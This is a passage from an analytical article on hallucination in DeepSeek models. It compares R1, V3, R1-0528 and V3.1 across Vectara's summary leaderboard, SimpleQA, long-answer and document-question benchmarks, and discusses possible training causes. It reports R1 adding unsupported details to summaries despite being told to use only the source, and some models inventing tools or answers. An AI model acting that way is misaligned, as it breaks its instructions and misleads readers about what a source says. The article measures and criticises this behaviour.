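Longer summaries don't explain the gap, because R1's averaged 77 words and V3's averaged 88. A faulty host, which apparently caused the problem in Jose's readability test, doesn't explain it either, because Vectara used DeepSeek's own service for both models.

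Vectara has a commercial interest in the result. It sells hallucination detection, the classifier is its own product, and one of its models ranked fifth on the leaderboard in August 2025. This is a good reason to check the figures with another method, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### How far other judges agree

Vectara did such a check itself, using a method from Google. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), several language models judge whether a response is fully supported by a document, which limits the influence of any one judge's bias. Vectara reported results for three pairs of judges:

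| Judge | R1 | V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.4 |

R1 does worse than V3 under all three pairs of judges, but the gap shrinks from 10.4 percentage points to between 1.1 and 1.4. With 831 independent summaries per model, these smaller gaps are only about 1.5 standard errors. The pairs also share judges, so their results are not independent of each other.

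By HHEM's scores, the typical summaries from the two models were about equally faithful. R1's median score was 0.91 and V3's was 0.93, but their means were 0.82 and 0.92, so a minority of poor summaries lowered R1's mean. V3's figures aren't quite consistent. With the reported mean and a standard deviation of 0.06, no more than about 2% of its scores could fall below 0.5, yet Vectara's reported hallucination rate for V3 is 3.9%. Vectara may have used different summaries or a different cut-off for the two calculations.

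The classifier also makes many mistakes on difficult summaries. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, compared its open version with human labels on four datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 65.8% when it judged whole summaries. This measure averages the share of hallucinated summaries caught and the share of sound ones cleared, so guessing would score 50%. The best language-model judges stayed below 78%. When ranking ten models, Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs differently from human annotators, while a new method that gives a language-model judge human-labeled examples differed on only six.

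These results may not apply exactly to R1's score, because Vectara says the leaderboard uses its commercial classifier, whereas Tamber and colleagues say it uses the open one. Either way, random mistakes would distort the rates more than the ranking of R1 and V3. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, most of V3's 3.9% could be false alarms, but R1 would still be far worse. The comparison would be misleading only if HHEM were more sensitive to R1's kind of error than to V3's, which some evidence suggests.

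### True but unsupported additions

One of the test passages reads, in full, "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1 summarized it as a South Korean television show with those hosts. The nationality is correct but isn't in the passage. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* calls this "overhelping". In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated, identified unnamed plants in a police raid as cannabis, and named COVID-19 where the article mentioned only "the disease".

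Vectara calls such additions benign hallucinations, meaning that general knowledge or common sense supports them and a reader would accept or welcome them. To find out how common they were, it randomly selected 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then examined both summaries:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign | Benign share |
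|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 | 71.7% |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 | 36.8% |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, but 26 of those were benign, so the two models made almost the same number of more serious errors. Vectara warned that its way of choosing articles may have inflated R1's benign share. It is also hard to decide which hallucinations are benign. *FaithBench* (2024), the benchmark that supplied the definition, reports low agreement among annotators on this.

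The same sample helps explain why the other judges showed a smaller gap. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, while a language model prompted only to say whether the summary contained hallucinations agreed on 14%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 8%, since four of the 50 R1 summaries were sound. Language-model judges evidently do not flag most benign additions. When Vectara told the judge to examine each sentence in turn, agreement rose to 78%.

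Vectara presented this as a reason to prefer HHEM, but its counts also suggest that HHEM misses many hallucinations. If the agreement rates refer to the same 50 articles, the figures are consistent only if HHEM judged between 40 and 46 of V3's summaries free of hallucination and the annotators found hallucinations in 12 to 15 of those, or nearly a third. These articles were probably harder than average, because R1 had usually hallucinated when summarizing them, but V3's true hallucination rate is still likely to be above 3.9%.

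Whether benign additions matter depends on the use. A casual reader may be glad to learn that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean. But a newspaper that prints "cannabis" because the word appeared in R1's summary publishes a claim that the police didn't make in the passage. Readers can't tell from the summary alone which of R1's additions are correct. R1 had also been told to use only the passage, so even a correct addition broke the instruction.

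### Tests of factual knowledge

Vectara's test measures source hallucination. On factual hallucination, where a model makes false statements from memory, the results are mixed.

R1 did better than V3 on short questions in English. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for V3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on SimpleQA and a smaller one on TriviaQA, an easier set of quiz questions. R1 did worse than V3 on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, which DeepSeek-AI attributed to refusals.

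*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's long answers had a smaller share of supported claims than V3's on all six benchmarks it used. The benchmarks asked for detailed responses, including biographies and explanations of objects or concepts. A program split each response into individual claims and searched Google for evidence to support each one.

| Test | Tested by | V3 | R1 |
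|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | *DeepSeek-R1* | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, correct answers | *DeepSeek-R1* | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| Long answers, share of claims supported | Chen and colleagues | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Long answers, supported claims per answer | Chen and colleagues | 30.7 | 27.0 |

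R1 also did well on a public benchmark that gives models recent articles and misleading questions that the articles don't answer. It made up answers to 17.3% of the 201 questions, which the benchmark's developer reported was better than V3's rate. The March 2025 update of V3 made up answers to 39.1%. R1 failed to answer only 8.0% of the questions that did have answers in the text, compared with 13.2% for the updated V3, so its lower rate of made-up answers did not come simply from refusing more often. The developer also criticized leaderboards on which a model grades summaries, citing a very high error rate and different rankings, but gave no figures.

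### How both pictures can be true

A model that knows *Weekly Idol* is South Korean would gain a point for recalling this in SimpleQA, but lose one for adding it to a summary in Vectara's test. The misleading questions each ask about a particular detail, so a reasoning model can search the article for that detail and notice that it is missing. A request for a summary doesn't direct the model to any particular gap. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the task while keeping the articles the same.

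It doesn't explain R1's poor results on long answers, where additional true claims earn credit. On LongFact, one of the six benchmarks, the averages suggest that V3 made roughly 57 claims per answer, of which 43 had support, while R1 made about 64, of which only 42 had support. SimpleQA can hide this tendency to add unsupported claims because its headline score counts only correct answers. A model that guesses instead of admitting ignorance can give both more right answers and more wrong ones.

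Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the overall quality of the long answers, and it picked R1's over V3's 55% of the time. A developer who relied on such comparisons could easily miss the decline in accuracy.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the rise?

R1 and V3 share a base model, but DeepSeek-AI gave them different supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as different RL. V3's lower hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that RL raised R1's.

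Vectara doubted that reasoning caused R1's hallucinations. It inserted R1's reasoning traces into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summaries. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, about the same as its usual 3.9%. Asking V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. R1's traces therefore don't seem to cause the same errors in another model, and the errors probably depend on how R1 uses a trace or writes a summary. The experiment doesn't show whether the training that taught R1 to reason also taught it to add unsupported information. At least one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, had a low rate of 0.8% on Vectara's leaderboard.

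Two parts of R1's training, as DeepSeek-AI describes it, may have caused overhelping, though neither explanation has been tested. One is the SFT data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the traces for general requests were meant to consider what users "truly need", including unstated needs. A model that learns to look for such needs might well tell a reader which country a television show comes from. The other is the helpfulness reward used in the last 400 steps of RL. DeepSeek-AI trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and if V3 preferred answers with extra context, RL would have reinforced the habit of adding it. DeepSeek-AI kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset as a whole, which discourages padding but not the addition of a word like "cannabis".

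SimpleQA accuracy rose in both of R1's RL stages and fell in the SFT stage between them, which is evidence against RL as the cause of factual errors. But DeepSeek-AI's table of scores for these stages doesn't include a test of unsupported statements in summaries, where R1 did worst.

Yao and colleagues compared more models and found that accuracy depended on whether training combined SFT and RL. Four models with both, including R1, answered more factual questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models with RL alone mostly did worse than their base models, and one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. That drop may reflect broken answers more than lost knowledge, since the researchers found that such models often repeated themselves or gave answers that didn't match their reasoning. The four distilled R1 models in the study, which had only SFT, lost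 between 1.7 and 9.6 points on average across the two tests. The researchers compared R1 with V3 because V3-Base was too expensive to run, so their R1 result has the same limitation as Vectara's.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, blame RL more directly. They found higher hallucination rates for R1 than for V3 on three benchmarks, and for the distilled models than for ordinary chat models of the same size. They also offer a theory for training in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, *y\** is that answer and *g* is the update that one attempt produces, then:

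$$\text{Var}(g)\approx p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\rVert^2$$

When *p* is 1%, the model learns nothing from 99 in 100 attempts, and the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its mean. This makes learning erratic. The model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find one that earns a reward, because it gets no signal to change if it always gives the same wrong answer.

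This is a good explanation of why RL might leave false beliefs in place on hard questions, but it is less convincing for R1's summaries, where the typical error is a true detail that the model should have left out. HaluEval, one of the three benchmarks, is also a narrower test than checking whether a model makes things up, because the model only has to judge which of two supplied answers is correct.

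Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, came closer to isolating the cause, but for a different kind of hallucination. They asked models to do things that required a tool, such as checking the current time, without providing a suitable one. A model failed if it invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on school arithmetic, which involves no tools, it failed more often as its arithmetic improved.

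They then trained the Qwen model to use tools, with the same data and rewards, either with or without a reasoning step:

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning rather than to RL in general. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task of calling tools much better, so it may have learned more thoroughly to always call one. R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek-AI trained by SFT on R1's output, failed 74.3% of the time when given no tool, against 34.8% for the ordinary Qwen chat model, so the tendency doesn't require RL on the model itself.

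RL can also reduce hallucination if the reward depends on how much the model hallucinates. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoned answers to factual questions, then trained it with GRPO. They rewarded the share of claims that were supported and added a bonus when another model preferred the answer to the original Llama's. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and their number per answer rose by 23%. Without the bonus, the model scored slightly higher on accuracy by including true statements that were less relevant to the question.

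This makes the choice of rewards a more likely cause than RL itself. On mathematics and programming, R1's rewards covered its answer, format and language, but not whether it kept to a source. The most useful comparison would be between Dev3 and R1, which differ only in the final RL stage. If Dev3 already added as many unsupported details to Vectara's articles as R1 did, the cause would be the SFT data or the earlier model that wrote most of it.

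## R1-0528: the claimed reduction in hallucination and its measurement

DeepSeek announced on 28 May 2025 that R1-0528 hallucinated about 45–50% less than the January R1 when rewriting and summarizing. It did not publish its test set, its method or the two hallucination rates it compared. Vectara's leaderboard later showed a 46% fall on summaries, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure, though the test is too small to confirm it closely. R1-0528 still hallucinated twice as often as V3 on that test. There is no good evidence of a similar improvement in factual hallucination. R1-0528 scored slightly lower than R1 on SimpleQA's obscure questions, and when asked about a document, it more often failed to give an answer that the document contained.

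### The claim and its wording

The figure comes from a DeepSeek post on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. GDN Online, a news site, reported that the post claimed a reduction of about 45–50% "in scenarios such as rewriting and summarizing", while a shorter post on X mentioned only improved performance. *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (Liu and Jia, 2025), an article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, also lists reading comprehension. These tasks all start from a text that the user supplies, so the claim concerns source hallucination.

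In English, DeepSeek gave no figure for the reduction. Its change log has one line on hallucinations, with the words "significantly suppressed". The model card, a description released with the weights, mentions "a reduced hallucination rate" alongside better function calling and a better experience for casual programming. The copy of the card in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* has a table comparing the two versions on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures hallucination in summaries.

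Retellings of the claim tended to omit its limits. Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities* said the reduction applied "particularly" to rewriting and summarizing, which suggests that it applied elsewhere too. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's version of the article (2025) rounded the range up to "halving AI hallucinations in key tasks". NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528*, a catalog page for programmers, advertises "reduced hallucination" without naming any tasks.

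Even the full version gives only a relative reduction, without a baseline. Cuts from 14% to 7% and from 40% to 20% are both 50% reductions, but a user would notice the second much more. The result also depends on what DeepSeek counted. If an old summary contains three unsupported statements and the new one contains one, counting statements gives a reduction of two-thirds, while counting summaries with at least one unsupported statement gives no reduction.

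DeepSeek said little more about how it had achieved the reduction. Liu and Jia write that R1-0528 has the same V3 base as R1. *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, an Alibaba Cloud post for Chinese developers, says that only the post-training changed. DeepSeek's model card credits the better reasoning to more computing power and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" during post-training, but doesn't connect either to hallucination. R1 had come with a detailed paper, but *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that DeepSeek did not disclose the update's fine-tuning data or methods.

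The shared base rules out the explanation that DeepSeek gave the model better knowledge through new pre-training. We don't know whether DeepSeek trained the finished R1 further or went back to V3-Base and trained that again. We also don't know whether it added a reward for keeping to a source, which would be the obvious remedy if the choice of rewards had caused the hallucination.

### Vectara's measurement

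Vectara's leaderboard of 12 August 2025 has results for both versions of R1 and both versions of V3. Its classifier, HHEM, checked each model's summaries of the same 831 documents:

| Model | Writes a reasoning trace | Hallucination rate | Summaries flagged | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | No | 3.9% | 32 | 88.2 |
| V3-0324 | No | 8.0% | About 66 | 78.9 |
| R1 | Yes | 14.3% | 119 | 77.1 |
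| R1-0528 | Yes | 7.7% | 64 | 138.9 |

The number of flagged summaries fell from 119 to 64 between the two versions of R1, which is a drop of 46%. Some of that could be chance. To estimate how much, we can take the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, since its error is roughly symmetrical:

$$\ln\frac{64}{119}\approx -0.62,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{64}-\frac{1}{831}+\frac{1}{119}-\frac{1}{831}}\approx 0.147$$

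A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.91 to −0.33. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.40 and 0.72, or a fall of 28% to 60%. The improvement on this test is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be a third or well over half. If DeepSeek's range were exactly right, a test of this size would produce a result inside it only about a quarter of the time, so the close agreement is partly luck.

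This calculation treats the two sets of summaries as independent. They aren't quite, because both versions summarized the same documents, and some documents are probably harder to summarize faithfully than others. If both versions had produced a flagged summary for the same 30 documents, for example, the interval would narrow to 31–58%. Vectara has published the summaries, so the exact overlap could be worked out.

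The classifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose that HHEM wrongly flags a share *f* of sound summaries and catches the same share of bad ones for both versions. Those false alarms appear in both rates, and removing them gives:

$$\text{relative fall}=\frac{14.3-7.7}{14.3-f}$$

The reduction is 46% with no false alarms and 58% with *f* at 3%. Under these assumptions, Vectara's figure would understate the improvement. But HHEM might catch a larger share of one version's errors than the other's, particularly as R1-0528's summaries are much longer.

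It is also unclear which errors went away. In the sample that Vectara's annotators checked by hand, 72% of R1's hallucinated summaries had only benign additions, such as a true detail that wasn't in the article. At that rate, about 85 of R1's 119 flagged summaries would be benign, and the count fell by only 55. R1-0528 could therefore be adding fewer true details while making as many serious errors as before, or it could have stopped making most of the serious ones. To find out, the annotators would have to repeat their check on R1-0528.

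R1-0528 didn't improve by declining difficult articles, because both versions summarized every document they were given. A difference in hosting probably doesn't explain the improvement either. Vectara says it used DeepSeek's own service for R1 but doesn't name its source for R1-0528. However, a badly run copy of the newer model would be more likely to raise its hallucination rate than to lower it.

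The update closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between R1 and V3, but R1-0528's hallucination rate is still about twice V3's, a difference of more than three standard errors. By this measure, a company choosing a DeepSeek model only to summarize documents would have been better off with V3, the chat model from December 2024.

### Longer summaries

R1-0528's summaries averaged 139 words, 80% more than R1's, even though Vectara's prompt asks for a "concise summary". Only two models on the leaderboard averaged more. Liu and Jia reported that DeepSeek had also tuned the model to write longer essays and fiction in a style that people would prefer, which may explain the extra length.

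R1-0528's lower rate is more impressive because its summaries were longer, and a longer summary has more places for an unsupported statement. For every 10,000 words of summary, R1 had about 18.5 flagged summaries and R1-0528 had about 5.5, or about 70% fewer.

But a longer summary can also be easier to get right. Many of the articles are so short that a 139-word summary could keep most of the original sentences with light changes. A model that compresses the same article into 77 words must combine and rephrase facts, and may get a connection wrong. Length alone doesn't appear to be enough, though. The two models on the leaderboard with longer summaries, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and Microsoft's WizardLM-2-8x22B, had hallucination rates of 16.1% and 11.7%.

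Asking both versions of R1 for summaries of about 80 words would show how much of the improvement depends on summary length. For users who want short summaries, that result would be more relevant than the leaderboard result.

### The March update of V3

V3-0324 doesn't write a reasoning trace before its answer, yet it hallucinated at twice the rate of the original V3 and at a rate indistinguishable from R1-0528's. A model evidently doesn't need to reason at length to add unsupported statements to a summary. The increase from V3 to V3-0324 is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

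DeepSeek's change log for March 2025 lists "Aligned with the R1 writing style" among the improvements to V3-0324. If R1's tendency to supply helpful context is part of that style, DeepSeek may have passed it to V3-0324 by training the model to write like R1. Imitation may also explain why R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled model invented tools so often.

This is only a hypothesis, and the change log gives reasons to doubt it. DeepSeek listed the new style under Chinese writing, but Vectara's articles are in English. The same update raised V3's accuracy on AIME from 39.6% to 59.4% and on GPQA from 59.1% to 68.4%, so DeepSeek must also have changed how it trained the model to solve problems. Either change could have affected the summaries, or neither. If the style was responsible, the additions in V3-0324's flagged summaries should be mostly true, like those in R1's. Annotators could check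 this.

V3-0324 and R1-0528 nearly tied on summaries, but on the benchmark of misleading questions that R1 did well on, V3-0324 made up answers about three times as often as R1-0528.

Vectara's leaderboard also includes R1T2-Chimera, which the company TNG built by merging the weights of DeepSeek models. It had a hallucination rate of 5.5% with summaries of only 79 words. This rate is lower than R1-0528's, but by slightly less than two standard errors. A model related to R1 can evidently be more faithful than R1 without writing longer summaries.

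### Questions about a document

The misleading questions are a closer match for reading comprehension, the extra task in Liu and Jia's list. The benchmark's developer added R1-0528 a day after its release. Alongside the 201 misleading questions are 2,612 that the articles do answer:

| Measure | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Made up an answer when there was none | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Failed to answer when there was one | 8.0% | 16.2% |
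| Average of the two | 12.65% | 14.56% |

R1-0528 made up about a quarter fewer answers, roughly half the 45–50% cut that DeepSeek claimed. The difference is about nine questions, or only 1.2 standard errors, so the result is consistent with both no improvement and the full claimed cut. The increase in unanswered questions is a much clearer change, at about nine standard errors.

R1-0528 therefore declined to answer more often. A model that does this will tend to make up fewer answers, whether or not it has become better at checking the text. R1-0528 ranked 21st on the developer's equally weighted average, down from R1's 11th place. Someone searching contracts might still prefer R1-0528 if an invented clause would do more damage than a missed one.

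The way the developer chose the misleading questions could also favor the newer model. The set includes only questions for which at least one model had made up an answer. If R1 was one of the models used in the selection, some questions are there because R1 got them wrong, and R1-0528 would look better on those even if it had not improved.

DeepSeek's own results add little evidence about the claimed reduction in hallucination. On FRAMES, which tests reasoning over several documents, R1 scored 82.5% and R1-0528 scored 83.0%, according to the model card. This doesn't contradict the claim, because FRAMES measures correct answers, and a wrong answer may come from a reasoning error rather than a hallucination. But it suggests that whatever improved had little effect on how often the model answered correctly from a set of documents.

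R1-0528 may behave differently in an app because of the instructions the app adds. The model card on Hugging Face includes DeepSeek's prompt for answering with web search results. For requests that call for a list, DeepSeek tells the model to avoid content that the results don't provide "unless necessary". For factual questions with very short answers, it allows the model to add one or two sentences of related information. Vectara's prompt, by contrast, requires the model to stick to the passage. Unsupported additions could therefore be more common in DeepSeek's search feature than on Vectara's leaderboard.

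### Questions answered from memory

SimpleQA is the only benchmark in DeepSeek's table on which R1-0528 did worse than R1, as The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google* pointed out. R1-0528 answered 27.8% of questions correctly, down from 30.1% for R1. The drop is small, and when Yao and colleagues ran the January R1 on SimpleQA themselves, they got 28.5%, 1.6 points below DeepSeek's figure for the same model. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general reduction in hallucination.

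The score doesn't rule out a reduction in hallucination, because it counts only correct answers. Suppose R1 answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly, and declines 10, while R1-0528 answers 28 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and declines 27. R1-0528 would score lower but make a quarter fewer false statements. This is a real possibility, given its reluctance on the document questions. DeepSeek must have had the wrong answers when it calculated the score, but its table doesn't separate them from refusals.

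A newer benchmark does separate them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 questions in 42 subjects, from law and medicine to programming. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The models had no documents or search tools, and the prompt told them that it was better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded each response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The two main measures are:

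$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model is right more often than it is wrong. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. This rate can differ widely between models with similar scores on an ordinary test, and a model that knows less can be more reliable than one that knows more. GPT-5 (high reasoning) answered 39% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22%.

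Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues work, reported in its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that R1-0528 was among the most accurate models with downloadable weights. But only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero on the index, so R1-0528 must have given at least as many wrong answers as right ones. It therefore often stated falsehoods on difficult questions. The announcement doesn't give its hallucination rate or compare it with the January R1, so we can't tell whether it did so less often than that model.

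A model's score on one kind of hallucination is a poor predictor of its score on the other. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) scored models separately on factual hallucination and on faithfulness to the user's instructions and material, with higher scores for fewer errors. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 49 for factual accuracy, but o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and V3 scored 80. So even if DeepSeek's figure for summarizing is exactly right, it does little to predict how often R1-0528 hallucinates when it has no document to work from.

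Long answers are the other obvious gap, because R1 did particularly badly on them when Chen and colleagues tested it. QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model they tested, at least gave more detail than its non-reasoning counterpart. It averaged 27.3 supported claims per answer, compared with 21.9, but only 38.3% of its claims were supported, compared with 51.4%. Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, after the update, but they call their model simply DeepSeek-R1, which suggests they tested the first version. They cite the January paper, but DeepSeek asks users of R1-0528 to cite it too, so the citation doesn't settle which version they used.

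A direct test of factual hallucination would be fairly easy to design. Both versions of R1 are available to download, and Artificial Analysis has released 600 of its questions. Running both versions on those questions under identical conditions would give a hallucination rate for each.

### More reasoning with fewer unsupported statements

DeepSeek promoted R1-0528 mainly as a better reasoner. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70.0% to 87.5%, and the average answer grew from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) confirmed a large improvement in its own tests, where R1's score on an index of seven benchmarks rose from 60 to 68. Output length grew less in those tests. The Decoder reported that the model used 99 million tokens to complete them, up from 71 million, and that Artificial Analysis attributed most of the improvement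 in scores to more reinforcement learning (RL).

The improvement also bears on the cost of DeepSeek's earlier corrections. R1-0528 largely removed R1's deficit to R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
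| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 71.6 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 27.8 |

Since all three models share a base, the most likely explanation is that R1 had too little training on hard problems. But DeepSeek hasn't said whether it kept the language-consistency reward or the conversational examples for the update, and the benchmarks don't measure how readable the new reasoning traces are. If DeepSeek dropped the reward and let languages mix more freely, that might be why the mathematics scores improved.

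R1-0528 used more reasoning tokens than R1 on mathematics problems and general benchmarks, but made fewer unsupported statements when summarizing Vectara's articles. This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes a model hallucinate. If each additional step were another chance to invent a fact, R1-0528 should have done worse than R1. However, R1-0528 may not reason for longer than R1 when it summarizes a 200-word article. Comparing the lengths of their reasoning traces on Vectara's articles would be more informative.

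More RL did not produce more hallucination in summaries either, if Artificial Analysis is right that DeepSeek used more of it. That fits the view that the rewards matter more than the amount of training. DeepSeek might have rewarded summaries for keeping to the source, much as Chen and colleagues rewarded supported claims. It might also have filtered unsupported additions out of the supervised examples, which would require no change to RL. Either method could reduce source hallucination without improving the model's memory for facts, which could explain why the model hallucinated less on Vectara's articles but scored slightly lower on SimpleQA.

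## V3.1 to V4.1: what happened to the faults afterwards

Language mixing was back by August 2025. Users of DeepSeek-V3.1 complained about mixed Chinese and English and about stray characters, and a month later DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus, to reduce both. DeepSeek didn't publish how often either fault occurred before or after the update. It still rewarded language consistency when it trained V3.2, which suggests that it expected the mixing to return without the reward. V3.1 hallucinated less often than R1-0528 on Vectara's summarization test, but the difference could be chance. For V4, DeepSeek published the share of factual questions that the models answered correctly, which doesn't show how often they made something up.

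### Stray characters in V3.1

Users complained about the character 极, which means "extreme". In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a programmer reported that V3.1 often inserted 极 into file paths when asked to add functions to existing files. For example, if the model wrote `src/极parser.py` instead of `src/parser.py`, the edit would fail or end up in a new file.

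Other users raised the problem on Hugging Face, the site where DeepSeek publishes its weights. One thread is titled "Have you guys noticed this '极''极''extreme' problem?", which lists the simplified character, its traditional form and the English word. Another thread's title describes garbled output during complicated tool calls.

The fault may not have started with V3.1. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, a user named alexchenyu described the same character, 极, appearing in the middle of English text from a compressed copy of R1-0528. It happened intermittently with English prompts of more than 50,000 tokens that contained code or formatted text. alexchenyu suspected that compression had caused a mismatch between the model and its tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, so that the software turned some other token into 极.

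That explanation doesn't fit V3.1 very well. A decoding error would probably produce one wrong character, not a Chinese character and an English word with the same meaning. If V3.1 inserted both, the model itself had probably learned to favor the idea of "extreme" in the wrong places, but the English word in the thread's title may be only a translation of 极. DeepSeek also responded with a new version of the model, which would be an odd fix if the fault existed only in other people's compressed copies.

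DeepSeek could have passed the habit from one model to the next through training data. A filter for mixed languages can easily miss one character in a trace of several thousand words, and a model fine-tuned on such traces might learn to insert the character too. DeepSeek hasn't said whether this happened.

In the Cursor report, the fault was in the model's actions, since a file path is part of an edit, not the reasoning before it. alexchenyu refers only to "the output". DeepSeek's notes on Terminus don't specify whether the Chinese-English mixing occurred in traces or answers, or in thinking or non-thinking mode.

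An English answer with a stray 极 meets the definition of language mixing, but the character has no meaning where it appears, and a single one can break a program. R1-Zero, by contrast, switched between words that made sense in context, and a mixed trace could still lead to a correct answer. The other complaint, about mixed Chinese and English, sounds much more like the problem in R1-Zero. V3.1 could not have inherited this from R1-Zero's weights, however, because DeepSeek trained V3.1 from a separate base model.

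### What Terminus changed

In the change log and the model card, DeepSeek claims only that Terminus reduced both problems, but its announcement promises "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek's hybrid reasoning model V3.1-Terminus delivers higher scores on tool-based agent tasks* repeated the stronger claim that the update eliminated random special characters.

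DeepSeek's model card compares the two versions on 12 benchmarks, none of which counts stray characters or language switches. The programmer who complained on Cursor's forum wrote that Terminus fixed the bug and asked Cursor to adopt it. The claim may have referred to DeepSeek's announcement, since the programmer evidently couldn't yet use Terminus in Cursor.

Even a user's satisfaction would be weak evidence that a rare fault had been fixed. If 1 edit in 100 contained a stray character, someone who made 50 edits would have a 61% chance of seeing none. Both versions are available to download, so a researcher could give each the same thousand editing tasks and search the file paths for Chinese characters. If Terminus produced none, its rate on such tasks would probably be below 0.3%.

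The update had little effect on most tests of reasoning without tools, and it improved several tests of tool use. The exception was web search in Chinese:

| Benchmark | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| Codeforces, rating | 2,091 | 2,046 |
| Terminal-bench (command-line tasks) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
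| BrowseComp (web search) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search in Chinese) | 49.2 | 45.0 |

The Decoder called the opposite results for English and Chinese search a tradeoff. In the same update, DeepSeek trained the model to keep its languages apart and changed the search agent's instructions and tools, and either change could have lowered the Chinese score.

### Language control in V3.2

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training in more detail. DeepSeek-AI first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. Each started from the same base model and had its own reinforcement learning (RL). The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the final model on these examples, then gave it one more stage of RL that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences.

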